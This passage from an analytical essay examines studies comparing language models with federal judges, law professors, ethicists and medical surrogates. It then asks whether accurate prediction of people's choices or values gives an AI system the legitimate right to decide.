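Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case was real, with small changes, and the made-up briefs focused on one easy point of law. Across four versions, the lower court's decision either agreed with a precedent or went against it, and the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal point. The defendant's character influenced the judges, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to matter more.

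Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it the facts, the briefs, the relevant law and a summary of earlier decisions, and asked whether it would affirm or reverse. The precedent had a strong effect on its decisions, and sympathy had none. Law students had taken part in the same experiment, and their decisions had followed the model's pattern, not the judges'. Posner and Saran then tried rewording their instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, without success. (They count 31 judges in the original experiment.)

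A formalist will probably conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. But Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, and a weak precedent need not decide a case. A careful formalist might therefore think the judges gave it too little weight and GPT-4o gave it too much. The experiment also had only about eight judges for each version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

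### A car accident in another state

Posner and Saran's second experiment used a case with a clearer legal answer. When a lawsuit has links to several states, the court must choose which state's law to apply. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case whose outcome depended on this choice. The judges sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state.

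Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. If two Nebraskans crash in Kansas, a Wyoming court should therefore use Kansas law and a South Dakota court should use Nebraska law. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, for eight versions in all. They found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges and, at best, weak evidence that the law did.

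In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 and other models. The table shows how often each model followed the law, using figures from *AI jako soudce*, a Czech press report from Computertrends.

| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
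| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A longer French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, also reports that GPT-5 made no errors and that the judges followed the law only slightly more than half the time. In two of the eight versions, every judge followed the law too. Two language models did no better than chance, so evidently not all such models follow rules strictly.

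The judges' 52% combines two different figures. Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and less than half the time in South Dakota. If each state had half the judges, an overall rate of 52% implies about 27% in South Dakota. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, add that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, which is what Wyoming's rule requires.

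Roughly three-quarters of the judges in both states seem to have chosen the law of the place of the accident. If three-quarters of judges preferred that law regardless of which state they sat in, they would follow their state's rule 75% of the time in Wyoming, 25% in South Dakota and 50% overall. The 77% may therefore reflect a preference that happened to match Wyoming's rule rather than obedience to it. Such a preference can't explain GPT-5's score, because GPT-5 had to switch from one law to the other when the court changed.

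According to the French account, the difference between the judges' results in the two states was not statistically significant, but a gap between 77% and 27% among 61 judges would hardly ever arise by chance. The two reports probably use different ways of counting.

Both experiments were also very different from ordinary judging. Each used variations on one short written case with one legal question, and nobody's freedom or money depended on the answer. The judges heard no witnesses or lawyers and had no law clerk to research a technical question. The models may have had an unfair advantage, because the original studies were public before OpenAI released GPT-5 and its training data could have included discussions of them.

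Newer models would not necessarily give different results. University of Maryland professors graded a model's answers to their final exams on the same curve as their students' answers. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that GPT-5.5 did no better than o3 had a year earlier, and possibly worse.

### How the choice of standard decides the winner

GPT-5 outscored the federal judges, 100% to 52%, if a good judge is one who applies the rule. If a good judge should depart from a rule that would do an injustice, the score has to distinguish good departures from bad ones. For example, if the law gives an unjust result in ten of 100 cases, a model that always follows the law reaches a just result in 90. A judge who departs from the law in eight of those ten cases, and by mistake in five of the others, follows the law in only 87 cases but reaches a just result in 93.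 A formalist would therefore prefer the model, while a realist would prefer the judge.

By the realist's count, a judge gains one case with each good departure from the law and loses one with each bad departure, so she beats the model if more than half of her departures are good. The judges in the car accident experiment departed from the law in 48% of their decisions, so at least 25 of every 48 departures would have to be improvements for them to beat the model. Anyone who thinks the judges were wise to follow the law only 52% of the time must also believe that the law gave the worse answer in at least a quarter of the decisions.

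In a draft of their study, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages. In *Bias in Choice of Law*, Klerman (2023) found some evidence that courts also lean towards plaintiffs in real vehicle accident cases. A person who thinks that accident victims should always receive full compensation may well count such departures from the law as improvements. But they can't account for all the departures, which occurred in six of the eight versions. If only one of the two states had a cap, the cap applied in four versions, so in at least two others some judges must have applied a cap when the law didn't have one.

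Even formalists could disagree about how many errors the judges made. Posner and Saran call any departure from the law an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but they accept that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion it gives her. South Dakota's "most significant relationship" standard does not obviously exclude the place where the cars collided. A formalist who reads it more broadly would count fewer errors in the same decisions.

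### Posner's reading and the reply that sympathy is bias

Posner thinks the comparison reflects well on the human judges. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes the conclusion in *Judge AI* that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. Posner and Saran also argue that, because GPT-4o decided the appeal much as the law students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

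We probably wouldn't want law students to decide cases instead of judges, but there are many reasons for that besides the way students treat precedent. Judges know how trials go wrong and when lawyers are exaggerating. But judges aren't necessarily better in every way they differ from students. A judge who last studied choice of law 30 years ago may know the doctrine less well than a student who took an exam on it last month.

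Critics of the judges can also reply that sympathy is bias. The war-crimes appeal was about whether the lower court got the law right, which does not depend on how likeable the defendant is. His character might properly affect his sentence, but the appeal was not about his sentence. People also find it easier to sympathize with someone who is well spoken or resembles them. The weaker bail judges in Angelova's study said they gave more importance to demographic factors, which suggests that sympathy may partly reflect a defendant's demographics.

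This reply seems right about the war-crimes experiment. Spamann and Kloehn varied how sympathetic the defendant was, not whether the legally correct result would be unjust, so the judges' response to his character isn't evidence that they depart from the law when fairness requires it. Testing that would require some cases in which following the rule does obvious harm and others in which it doesn't. A wise judge would depart from the rule mainly in the first group, while an inconsistent one would depart equally often in both. People would still argue about how to classify the cases, but they could probably agree on the extreme ones.

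Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training on published opinions. These contain the "official story" of law, in which judges follow precedent, and don't always include the judge's real reasons. He also thinks that AI cannot replace judges because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. If the official story is as incomplete as he says, the same objection applies to judges. When a judge reverses a conviction out of sympathy but cites only precedent, an appeal court cannot review the real reason. The realist's defence of departing from a rule is much stronger when the judge says openly that the rule is unjust in this case and explains why.

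Courts cannot avoid the dispute between formalists and realists by handing cases to a model. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value judgment removed from one stage of a legal decision reappears at another. A court that uses GPT-5 to decide cases because it always follows the rule has chosen formalism for all of those cases. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, likewise reject the claim that language models can make judging more objective.

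Coan and Surden also asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about the questions in two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in university admissions. The models largely agreed with each other, but their answers varied a good deal with the wording of the question. Both models reversed themselves every time Coan and Surden offered counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce. These models are much older than GPT-5, and newer ones may hold their positions better. But the constitutional questions also differ in kind from the one in the accident case. A judge in Wyoming has a rule that specifies which state's law to apply, whereas a judge deciding whether the Constitution protects abortion must first adopt a theory of how to read it. GPT-5's perfect score on the accident case is not evidence about which theory to adopt.

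### Models that disagree about contracts

Different models' answers can also favor different sides in a legal dispute. Lawyers have long argued about *efficient breach*, which is breaking a contract because a better offer more than covers the damages. Suppose a supplier has promised a machine to one customer and would owe $2,000 for failing to deliver it. Another customer then offers enough to raise the supplier's profit by $3,000. If the supplier breaks the contract and pays the damages, it is $1,000 better off and the first customer has lost nothing. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a contractual duty was only a choice between performing and paying damages. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that deliberately breaking a promise wrongs the other party in a way that money cannot put right.

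Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems. Every model correctly calculated that, in the case they gave it, breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, but the models' advice differed widely. With no instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%.

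Like the two bail judges, the models agree on the numbers but give different advice because some put more weight on the promise itself. Each model may be highly consistent, so the difference is not noise within a model, and no later event could show which advice was right.

The weight that a model gives to a promise varies with the role it is assigned and the terms of the contract. When Rizner and Krzus told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time with or without that instruction. A clause that set the damages in advance raised the rate of recommending breach by 8.9 points on average. Experiments by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found a similar effect in people, who treat such a clause as permission to break the contract.

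Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and the study is one of the company's working papers, so independent replication would be useful. But a 96-point gap is hard to dismiss. A company that wants to break its contracts could choose GPT-5 as its adviser and describe the advice as neutral. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model and prompts they used and check important advice on several systems. Parties who expect to rely on AI could also name a model in the contract. That would stop either side from choosing a model for its answer once a dispute begins, though the parties would still have to choose between rival views of what a promise is.

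### Grading law exams

Exam grading has no agreed right answer either, but in one study a language model and law professors mostly agreed. Posner and four other professors had the model regrade exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that the model's grades correlated highly with the professors'. In some cases, the agreement was almost as close as when a professor regrades the same exams later.

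No grader can be expected to match a professor's grades more closely than the professor can, so this is an impressive result. It shows that the model can reproduce a professor's grading, but not that the grading is right. Posner himself says that there is no objective grade and that each exam probably has a range of reasonable ones. Correlation also doesn't measure how generous a grader is. A model that grades every exam ten points lower than the professor does will still correlate perfectly with the professor. That does no harm if the school grades on a curve, but it may fail several students if there is a fixed pass mark.

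The agreement was closest when the professor supplied a detailed rubric listing what earns points. A rubric makes part of the professor's standard explicit, so the model can apply it without getting tired or letting one exam affect the next. But the professor writes the rubric before reading the answers, so a grader who follows it strictly will give no points for a good argument that nobody expected.

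Posner suspects that AI grading would be more consistent and therefore fairer, and that this would make students' grades more legitimate. Whether making fewer errors gives a grader the right to grade is a separate question. He also sees AI as a supplement to professors rather than a replacement. A school could have a model regrade every exam and ask the professor to look again wherever the two grades are far apart. No one would have to decide beforehand whether the professor or the model is right, and the professor would spend extra time only on the exams where a second look is most likely to matter.

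### What ratings of advice measure

Researchers can also ask people which advice they think is better. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In another comparison, participants preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments to those written by a representative sample of Americans.

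Experts can have similar preferences. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports on a study in which 16 professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions. They then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the model's answer 75% of the time.

The law professors' ratings are stronger evidence of quality than ratings of moral advice. Many questions about contract law have answers a specialist can check, and a professor will notice if an answer misstates the law. Someone rating advice about whether to report a brother's tax fraud has nothing comparable to check it against, so "correct" means that the rater agrees with the advice or finds the argument for it convincing.

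A high average can also hide disagreement. Of 100 people reading about the brother, 60 might put loyalty to family first and 40 might put honesty first. If two answers are equally well written, the one that recommends silence will win 60 to 40. It would lose by the same margin if the readers' views were split the other way, so the vote doesn't settle whether loyalty or honesty should come first.

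Style probably affects the ratings too. A newspaper columnist has to entertain readers as well as advise one of them, and may be blunt where a model's answers are patient and reassuring. Models can also write very persuasively, which could raise their ratings whether or not the advice is wise. Researchers could test for this by having a model write two equally polished answers to each dilemma with opposite recommendations, such as reporting the brother and keeping quiet. If participants rate both answers above the columnist's, they are responding to the model's writing rather than its recommendation.

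## Whether predicting what people value can replace their choosing

When informed people disagree about which decision is best, one option is to ask what the people affected would choose instead of looking for a neutral standard. This turns a question about values back into a prediction task, because researchers can record what people choose and score forecasts against it.

1. The right decision is the one the affected person would make.
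2. A model predicts that decision better than whoever decides now.
3. So the model should decide.

Predicting the person's own choice would repair the weakest part of the transfer argument, because that choice would be both the measured outcome in premise 2 and the standard in premise 4. The argument is most persuasive in medicine, where doctors often have to treat people who cannot say what they want.

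### How often relatives are right

If an American patient loses the ability to decide and hasn't appointed anyone to decide for them, most states tell doctors to turn to a relative, chosen in a fixed order of kinship. This *surrogate* is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a rule called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the rule into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Evidence about how accurately a patient's choice can be predicted bears only on the factual question.

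A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, summarized in their 2007 paper *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, covered 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma from which they were unlikely to wake. Their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than those the law would have assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. In several studies, doctors did worse than surrogates.

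*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin. A harder test is whether they do better than someone who knows only what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they otherwise don't. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The tie is approximate because the researchers had to decide how to apply the rule to vague descriptions such as "unlikely". Still, the rule did about as well as surrogates who were mostly family, without using any information about who the patient was.

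Two equally accurate ways of predicting patients' wishes can make different mistakes. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose that of 100 patients in such a coma, 75 would refuse treatment and 25 would want it. A rule that follows the majority's preference would withhold treatment from everyone and be right 75 times. Suppose the relatives would also be right 75 times, correctly identifying 60 of the patients who would refuse treatment and 15 of those who would want it. The rule would let 25 people die against their wishes, while the relatives would let 10 die against their wishes and keep 15 alive against theirs. Anyone who thinks it is worse to let people die against their wishes than to keep them alive against their wishes should prefer the relatives, even though the two methods would score the same in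 a study of accuracy. So even a decision that aims only to follow the patient's own choice requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of error, as bail decisions do.

### Predictors built from data

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, attitudes and treatment preferences, and a statistical model would estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that this does not respect the patient as an individual. A 70-year-old Catholic widow would get the treatment that other elderly Catholic widows had said they wanted, whatever her own reasons were.

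In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed to meet this objection with the P4, a language model trained further on the patient's own data, which might include emails, health records or interviews.

Nobody has yet published a full test of a P4, but Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, tested a simpler machine-learning version on 1,811 Swiss survey participants. They built three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used data of the kind found in health records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, and the most accurate was right 70.6% of the time.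 As with forecasts of reoffending, accuracy means little unless we also know how common each answer was.

Language models have achieved similar figures under easier conditions. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy after seeing some of each patient's other choices. In another of her experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently from the same project, used 50 synthetic patients whose answers were derived from real choices about cancer care. Such answers may well be more orderly than those of a frightened person in hospital. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That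 would be impressive if participants chose before seeing the prototype's suggestion, but much less so if they saw it first.

### Whether the model predicts the person or the average

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer their critics partly by citing a simulation of 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews. They put its accuracy at about 85% and say that a similar result for medical preferences would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation matched 68% of them, the same percentage that relatives predict correctly.

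A model can also get a high score without using anything about the individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer to a question into the average answer and that person's deviation from it. In four public datasets, language models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four.

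Ahn and colleagues tested whether the deviations were mostly random, and therefore unpredictable, using a survey that had asked the same people the same questions about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation was stable. Most of that was specific to the question, as when one person likes jazz and dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered roughly a tenth of it, while people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Giving a model more background about each person helped a little, but training it further on human answers made it worse at this.

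These questions were not about dying, and the results varied by subject. The model predicted people's support for policies far better than their answers to the other questions, perhaps because the background information was more relevant. Still, a P4 that mostly predicts the average would again give the widow the treatment that other people want, which is the objection the P4 was supposed to answer.

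*Digital twins*, models built to imitate particular people, have had similar trouble elsewhere. In a consumer-choice study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), they predicted individual choices with less than 60% accuracy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn a person's moral preferences about kidney allocation from 20 of their decisions. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted the person's other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also decline to choose.

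This suggests that an algorithm can predict someone's weights fairly well, at least in a narrow set of similar cases, if the person has already made choices that reveal them. But someone who has answered 20 questions about ventilators and feeding tubes has nearly written an *advance directive*, a record of which treatments they would want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes this sort of dilemma its main objection. If a patient has left clear evidence of their wishes, the doctor can read it, and if not, the model has little evidence to predict from. The dilemma seems too strict, because no directive covers every situation, and a model could fill a gap by extending the patient's own 20 choices to a twenty-first case.

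### Which choice to predict

Developers who planned a resuscitation tool found it hard to say what it should predict. In a BMJ blog post, they list several possibilities, including the instructions a patient had on file, those the patient would have wanted, and those the patient and a doctor would have agreed on. These can differ for the same person. A man might have "resuscitate" on his file because nobody asked him, decide against resuscitation if he thought about it alone, and change his mind after a doctor explained his chances.

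The philosophical version of the problem is whether to predict the patient's choice or the values behind it. Earp and colleagues prefer to predict the values. In their example, a patient has refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, and they say that doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs on that basis once he is incapacitated. Most people would probably want the same for themselves. Researchers can check a prediction of his choice by asking him, but to check a prediction of his values, they must first decide which of his choices express them. A choice made from fear of needles may not express his values, but one made from fear of depending on others is harder to classify. The measured outcome is therefore a proxy again, which is the earlier difficulty with premise 2 of the transfer argument.

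The timing of the choice matters too. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers usually ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses, and they can rarely check the answers afterwards, because a patient who dies can't say whether the decision was right and one who recovers may be glad to be alive for reasons the illness gave him. A figure such as 70.6% therefore measures agreement with a questionnaire. This uncertainty doesn't favour surrogates over a model, because they face it too.

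### Predicting what ordinary people find reasonable

Courts, too, sometimes have to decide what other people would think. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a business student tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had priced at 7,000,000 Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood had no evidence of how viewers had understood the advertisement, but ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it as an offer. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether language models could supply such evidence. It repeated three earlier experiments on laypeople, with language models as the participants.

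In the first, 12 models judged people who had caused accidents after failing to take a precaution. The precaution was either common or rare, and either cheap or expensive. Like the laypeople, most of the models judged the omission more harshly when the precaution was common and gave little weight to its cost. However, learning that it was common raised laypeople's ratings of negligence by an average of 5 points on a 21-point scale, and those of the closest model by 2.6. (The closest model reached 4.6 points when the models were not playing characters with assigned backgrounds.)

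A difference of this size could change a verdict. Suppose a landlord who didn't install a smoke alarm falls 3 points short of negligence if few landlords install them. If most do, laypeople would add 5 points and find him negligent, while the model would add 2.6 and clear him. Arbel concludes that models can identify what matters to people but may not reproduce how much it matters. This is a serious limitation for decisions that depend on how much weight each factor gets.

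The other two experiments gave mixed results. When asked about a hidden $2.99 charge in a contract, some models answered like laypeople and others more like graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools. In the last experiment, a shopper wants reward points and plans to give the item away. Laypeople thought a lie about the points would matter more to him than a lie about what the item was, yet they also thought he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Most of the nine models tested did not reproduce this combination of judgments.

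Arbel compares models to a dictionary that a judge might consult, and does not want them to replace judges. The comparison suits the Pepsi case, because how viewers understood the advertisement is a question of fact, but it suits negligence less well. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932 that common practice is never the final measure of reasonable care, since some precautions are so necessary that courts must require them even if everyone omits them. If laypeople judge care mainly by what others do, a court that relied on even a perfect forecast of their opinions would repeat the mistake that Hand wanted courts to correct.

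### Choices that settle what is right

A choice can be *evidence* of what is right. If a man always orders the fish, his host has good reason to serve him fish, because his past choices show what he enjoys. A choice can also help *make* something right, as when an owner gives away her car. If a friend correctly predicts that she would give it to him but drives off in it before she has decided, he has still stolen it.

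John Rawls similarly argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the distribution of money after a series of fair bets is fair only because people actually placed the bets. Nobody may take $100 from a man on the ground that he would have lost it in a fair game. Even a perfectly accurate forecast cannot replace a choice that makes the outcome fair, though a good enough forecast can replace a choice that is only evidence of what people value.

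The case for forecasting what a patient would choose is strongest when he is unconscious. He cannot choose, so a forecast takes no choice away from him, and his earlier statements are evidence of the values that should guide his treatment. If he were awake, the same forecast would justify much less. A surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient would agree to an operation must still ask, and operating without asking wrongs the patient even if she would have said yes.

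Even the unconscious man may have already chosen who should decide for him. Suppose he signed a form appointing his wife because he wanted her to decide. A hospital that overruled her because a model was right 71% of the time and wives only 68% would override that choice. Shalowitz and colleagues raised this problem in 2007, when they asked whether patients care more about what is decided or about who decides it. They suggested letting people state on their advance directives whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor. If the man had chosen the predictor, his choice would give it authority, even if his wife turned out to predict his wishes more accurately.

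Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that would bring the patient's choice in earlier: a P4 could fill in a draft directive while the patient is still well enough to correct it. The forecast would save the patient work, and the patient, who alone knows the answer, could catch any mistakes.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an AI that can predict election results with certainty. They argue that announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. If votes were only evidence of what the public wants, a perfect model of every adult would be better evidence than an election with 60% turnout, and we should prefer the model's result even when the election produced a different winner, which few people would accept.

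In British local elections, a candidate who has no opponent takes the seat without a poll, but the other residents had the chance to stand or to nominate someone and did not take it. Replacing the election with a forecast would remove that chance. It would also gradually weaken the opinions being forecast, since people who know they will never vote have less reason to follow a campaign or form a view of the candidates.

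Marriage is the decision where a prediction can least replace a choice. Suppose a model could predict with certainty that a woman would accept her partner's proposal and that they would be happy together for 50 years. They would still not be married, and a registrar who recorded them as married because of the forecast would be recording something false. Only her own "yes" commits her to him. She might reasonably use the forecast to decide, and might refuse him if it predicted a miserable divorce.

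Current models seem to predict worst in cases like that of an unconscious patient, where a forecast has the best claim to replace a choice. Treating him requires knowing how he differs from other people, which models mostly fail to predict. Forecasting public opinion requires only the overall pattern. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues used, the models' average answers to 133 questions correlated .774 with people's averages. But the predicted answers to a typical question were only about 63% as spread out as the real ones, so the forecast would tend to leave out people with unusual opinions.

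### An AI that knew our values perfectly

Scientists' choice of research questions falls somewhere between the patient's choice and the election. Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that an AI with a perfect understanding of human values should choose the questions. They answer that values are "not fixed facts waiting to be discovered". Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that the people affected settle which questions matter by deliberating together. Even an AI that picked the right question would bypass the process by which a community decides what it cares about.

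This answer combines two claims. The first is that people form their values partly by discussing them, as the Denver policymakers and the bail judge with a provisional threshold might do. That is a good reason to distrust a model trained on opinions people held before any discussion, but a perfect forecaster could predict the outcome of the discussion too. The objection to such a forecaster therefore rests on the second claim, that the decision gets its authority from people actually deliberating. People also dispute whether deciding well can itself give someone authority, and the election example shows only that most of us don't think accurate prediction is enough.

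The second part of the objection is harder to answer. Scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. Suppose a foundation can fund ten arthritis projects, which eight professors normally choose in a closed meeting. A model forecasts that patients would put fatigue first, while the professors prefer joint imaging. Rejecting the forecast would not protect deliberation among patients, because the patients were not deliberating in the first place.

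Heidari and Mohseni reply that this failing is a reason to make deliberation more inclusive, rather than to replace it. That seems right as an aim for the foundation, but it is less helpful if the foundation has to spend the money by March and cannot organize a patients' assembly before then. If the only options are the professors' guess and a better forecast of what patients want, there is a stronger case that the forecast reflects patients' values. The professors may still know more about which projects are feasible, and unlike the model, they can be held accountable for their choice.

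The foundation usually has other options, though. It could spend an afternoon asking a dozen patients what the forecast gets wrong. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI systems that combine people's preferences and propose research agendas, provided that people set the standards for judging the proposals, can give reasons for what they adopt and keep real power to reject the rest. They also accept that full deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, and that communities should save it for important decisions. The risk is that a funder will treat the forecast as a substitute for consultation because it is cheaper than meeting patients.

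### Forecasts inside a group discussion

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine forecasts people's preferences but doesn't let those forecasts decide the outcome. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the winning statements. The members rate these and write criticisms, and the system produces a revised version for them to judge.

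The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together over the discussion. The mediators were other participants assigned to the role, so a professional might have done better. The preference may also partly reflect the quality of the writing, as with ratings of moral advice, and closer agreement doesn't prove that the group reached a wiser view.

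The forecasts in this system save members from reading many drafts that most of them would dislike. If a forecast is wrong about someone, she can give the statement a low rating and explain why. Skipping the ratings and publishing the draft with the best predicted rankings would be quicker and might often produce the same statement, but the group would not have agreed to it.

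## Whether better decisions give a right to decide

Most reserved decisions don't depend on the agreement of the people they affect. A court doesn't need a defendant's agreement to sentence him, so its right to do so must come from something else. One possible source is the principle in premise 5 of the transfer argument that whoever decides better should decide.

Tennis shows that a good result, the right to decide and public acceptance do not always go together. For more than a century, line judges at Wimbledon called balls in or out. A viewer at home with a slow-motion replay could sometimes see that a call was wrong, but the line judge's call still counted, even if the crowd booed it. In 2025, the tournament replaced the line judges with an electronic system. Accuracy was a good reason for the change, but it did not by itself give the system authority. Similar cameras had been in use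 for years, but they settled only the calls that players challenged, because the rules allowed nothing more.

Premise 5 is false even in tennis if it means that the better decider already has the right to decide. It is more plausible as advice to whoever assigns that right, such as a tournament committee or a legislature. Whether advice that suits a tennis tournament also suits a court is a harder question.

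### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund examined a similar inference in politics. He wanted to answer the argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by the people who know most, which Danaher sets out in *The Threat of Algocracy*.

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at recognizing those outcomes.
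3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people make them.
4. So decisions are more likely to be legitimate if power lies with those people.

This argument is close to the transfer argument if an algorithm replaces the knowledgeable few, and step 3 serves the same purpose as premise 5. Estlund rejects step 3 in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that someone who knows better still has to explain what makes them the boss. A dietitian may know what her brother should eat, and he might live longer if he obeyed her, but she has no right to decide what he eats.

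Estlund also thinks that a government may coerce people only on grounds acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably doubt a claim to superior wisdom, because a well-educated elite may share a bias that nobody has detected. A defendant could doubt a program trained on his local police's records for the same reason, even if it had passed every known test for bias.

Judges, however, also rule over people who never chose them, and states appoint them partly for their knowledge. Estlund can answer that knowledge only makes a judge a good candidate, and that her authority comes from her appointment. That seems right, but a legislature could appoint a program in the same way. His point refutes the claim that an algorithm may rule because it is accurate. To show that appointing one would be wrong, a critic has to identify something people lose when no human decides.

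### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

A right to decide may depend on accountability as well as on making better decisions. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, connects legitimacy with how institutions treat the people they have power over. When an official decides about someone's liberty or benefits, respect for that person requires a good reason and a way for them to show that it doesn't hold in their case. Somebody must be able to listen, change the decision and take the blame if it was careless. When software is used, there may be nobody in that position, because the decision seems to come from no one.

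A consistent decision can still be arbitrary. The chapter borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent and those that are arbitrary because they have no good basis. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but the runners he turns away can still complain that shoe colour has nothing to do with winning races.

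In one real case, an automated system decided whether disabled people would get a state-provided carer. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. A caseworker with any discretion would have seen at once that this was absurd, but the form had no place to note it.

Defenders of algorithms often reply that human minds are black boxes too. The chapter counters by citing the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons from officials precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to error. The reasons give other people something to check, even if they don't accurately record the official's thoughts.

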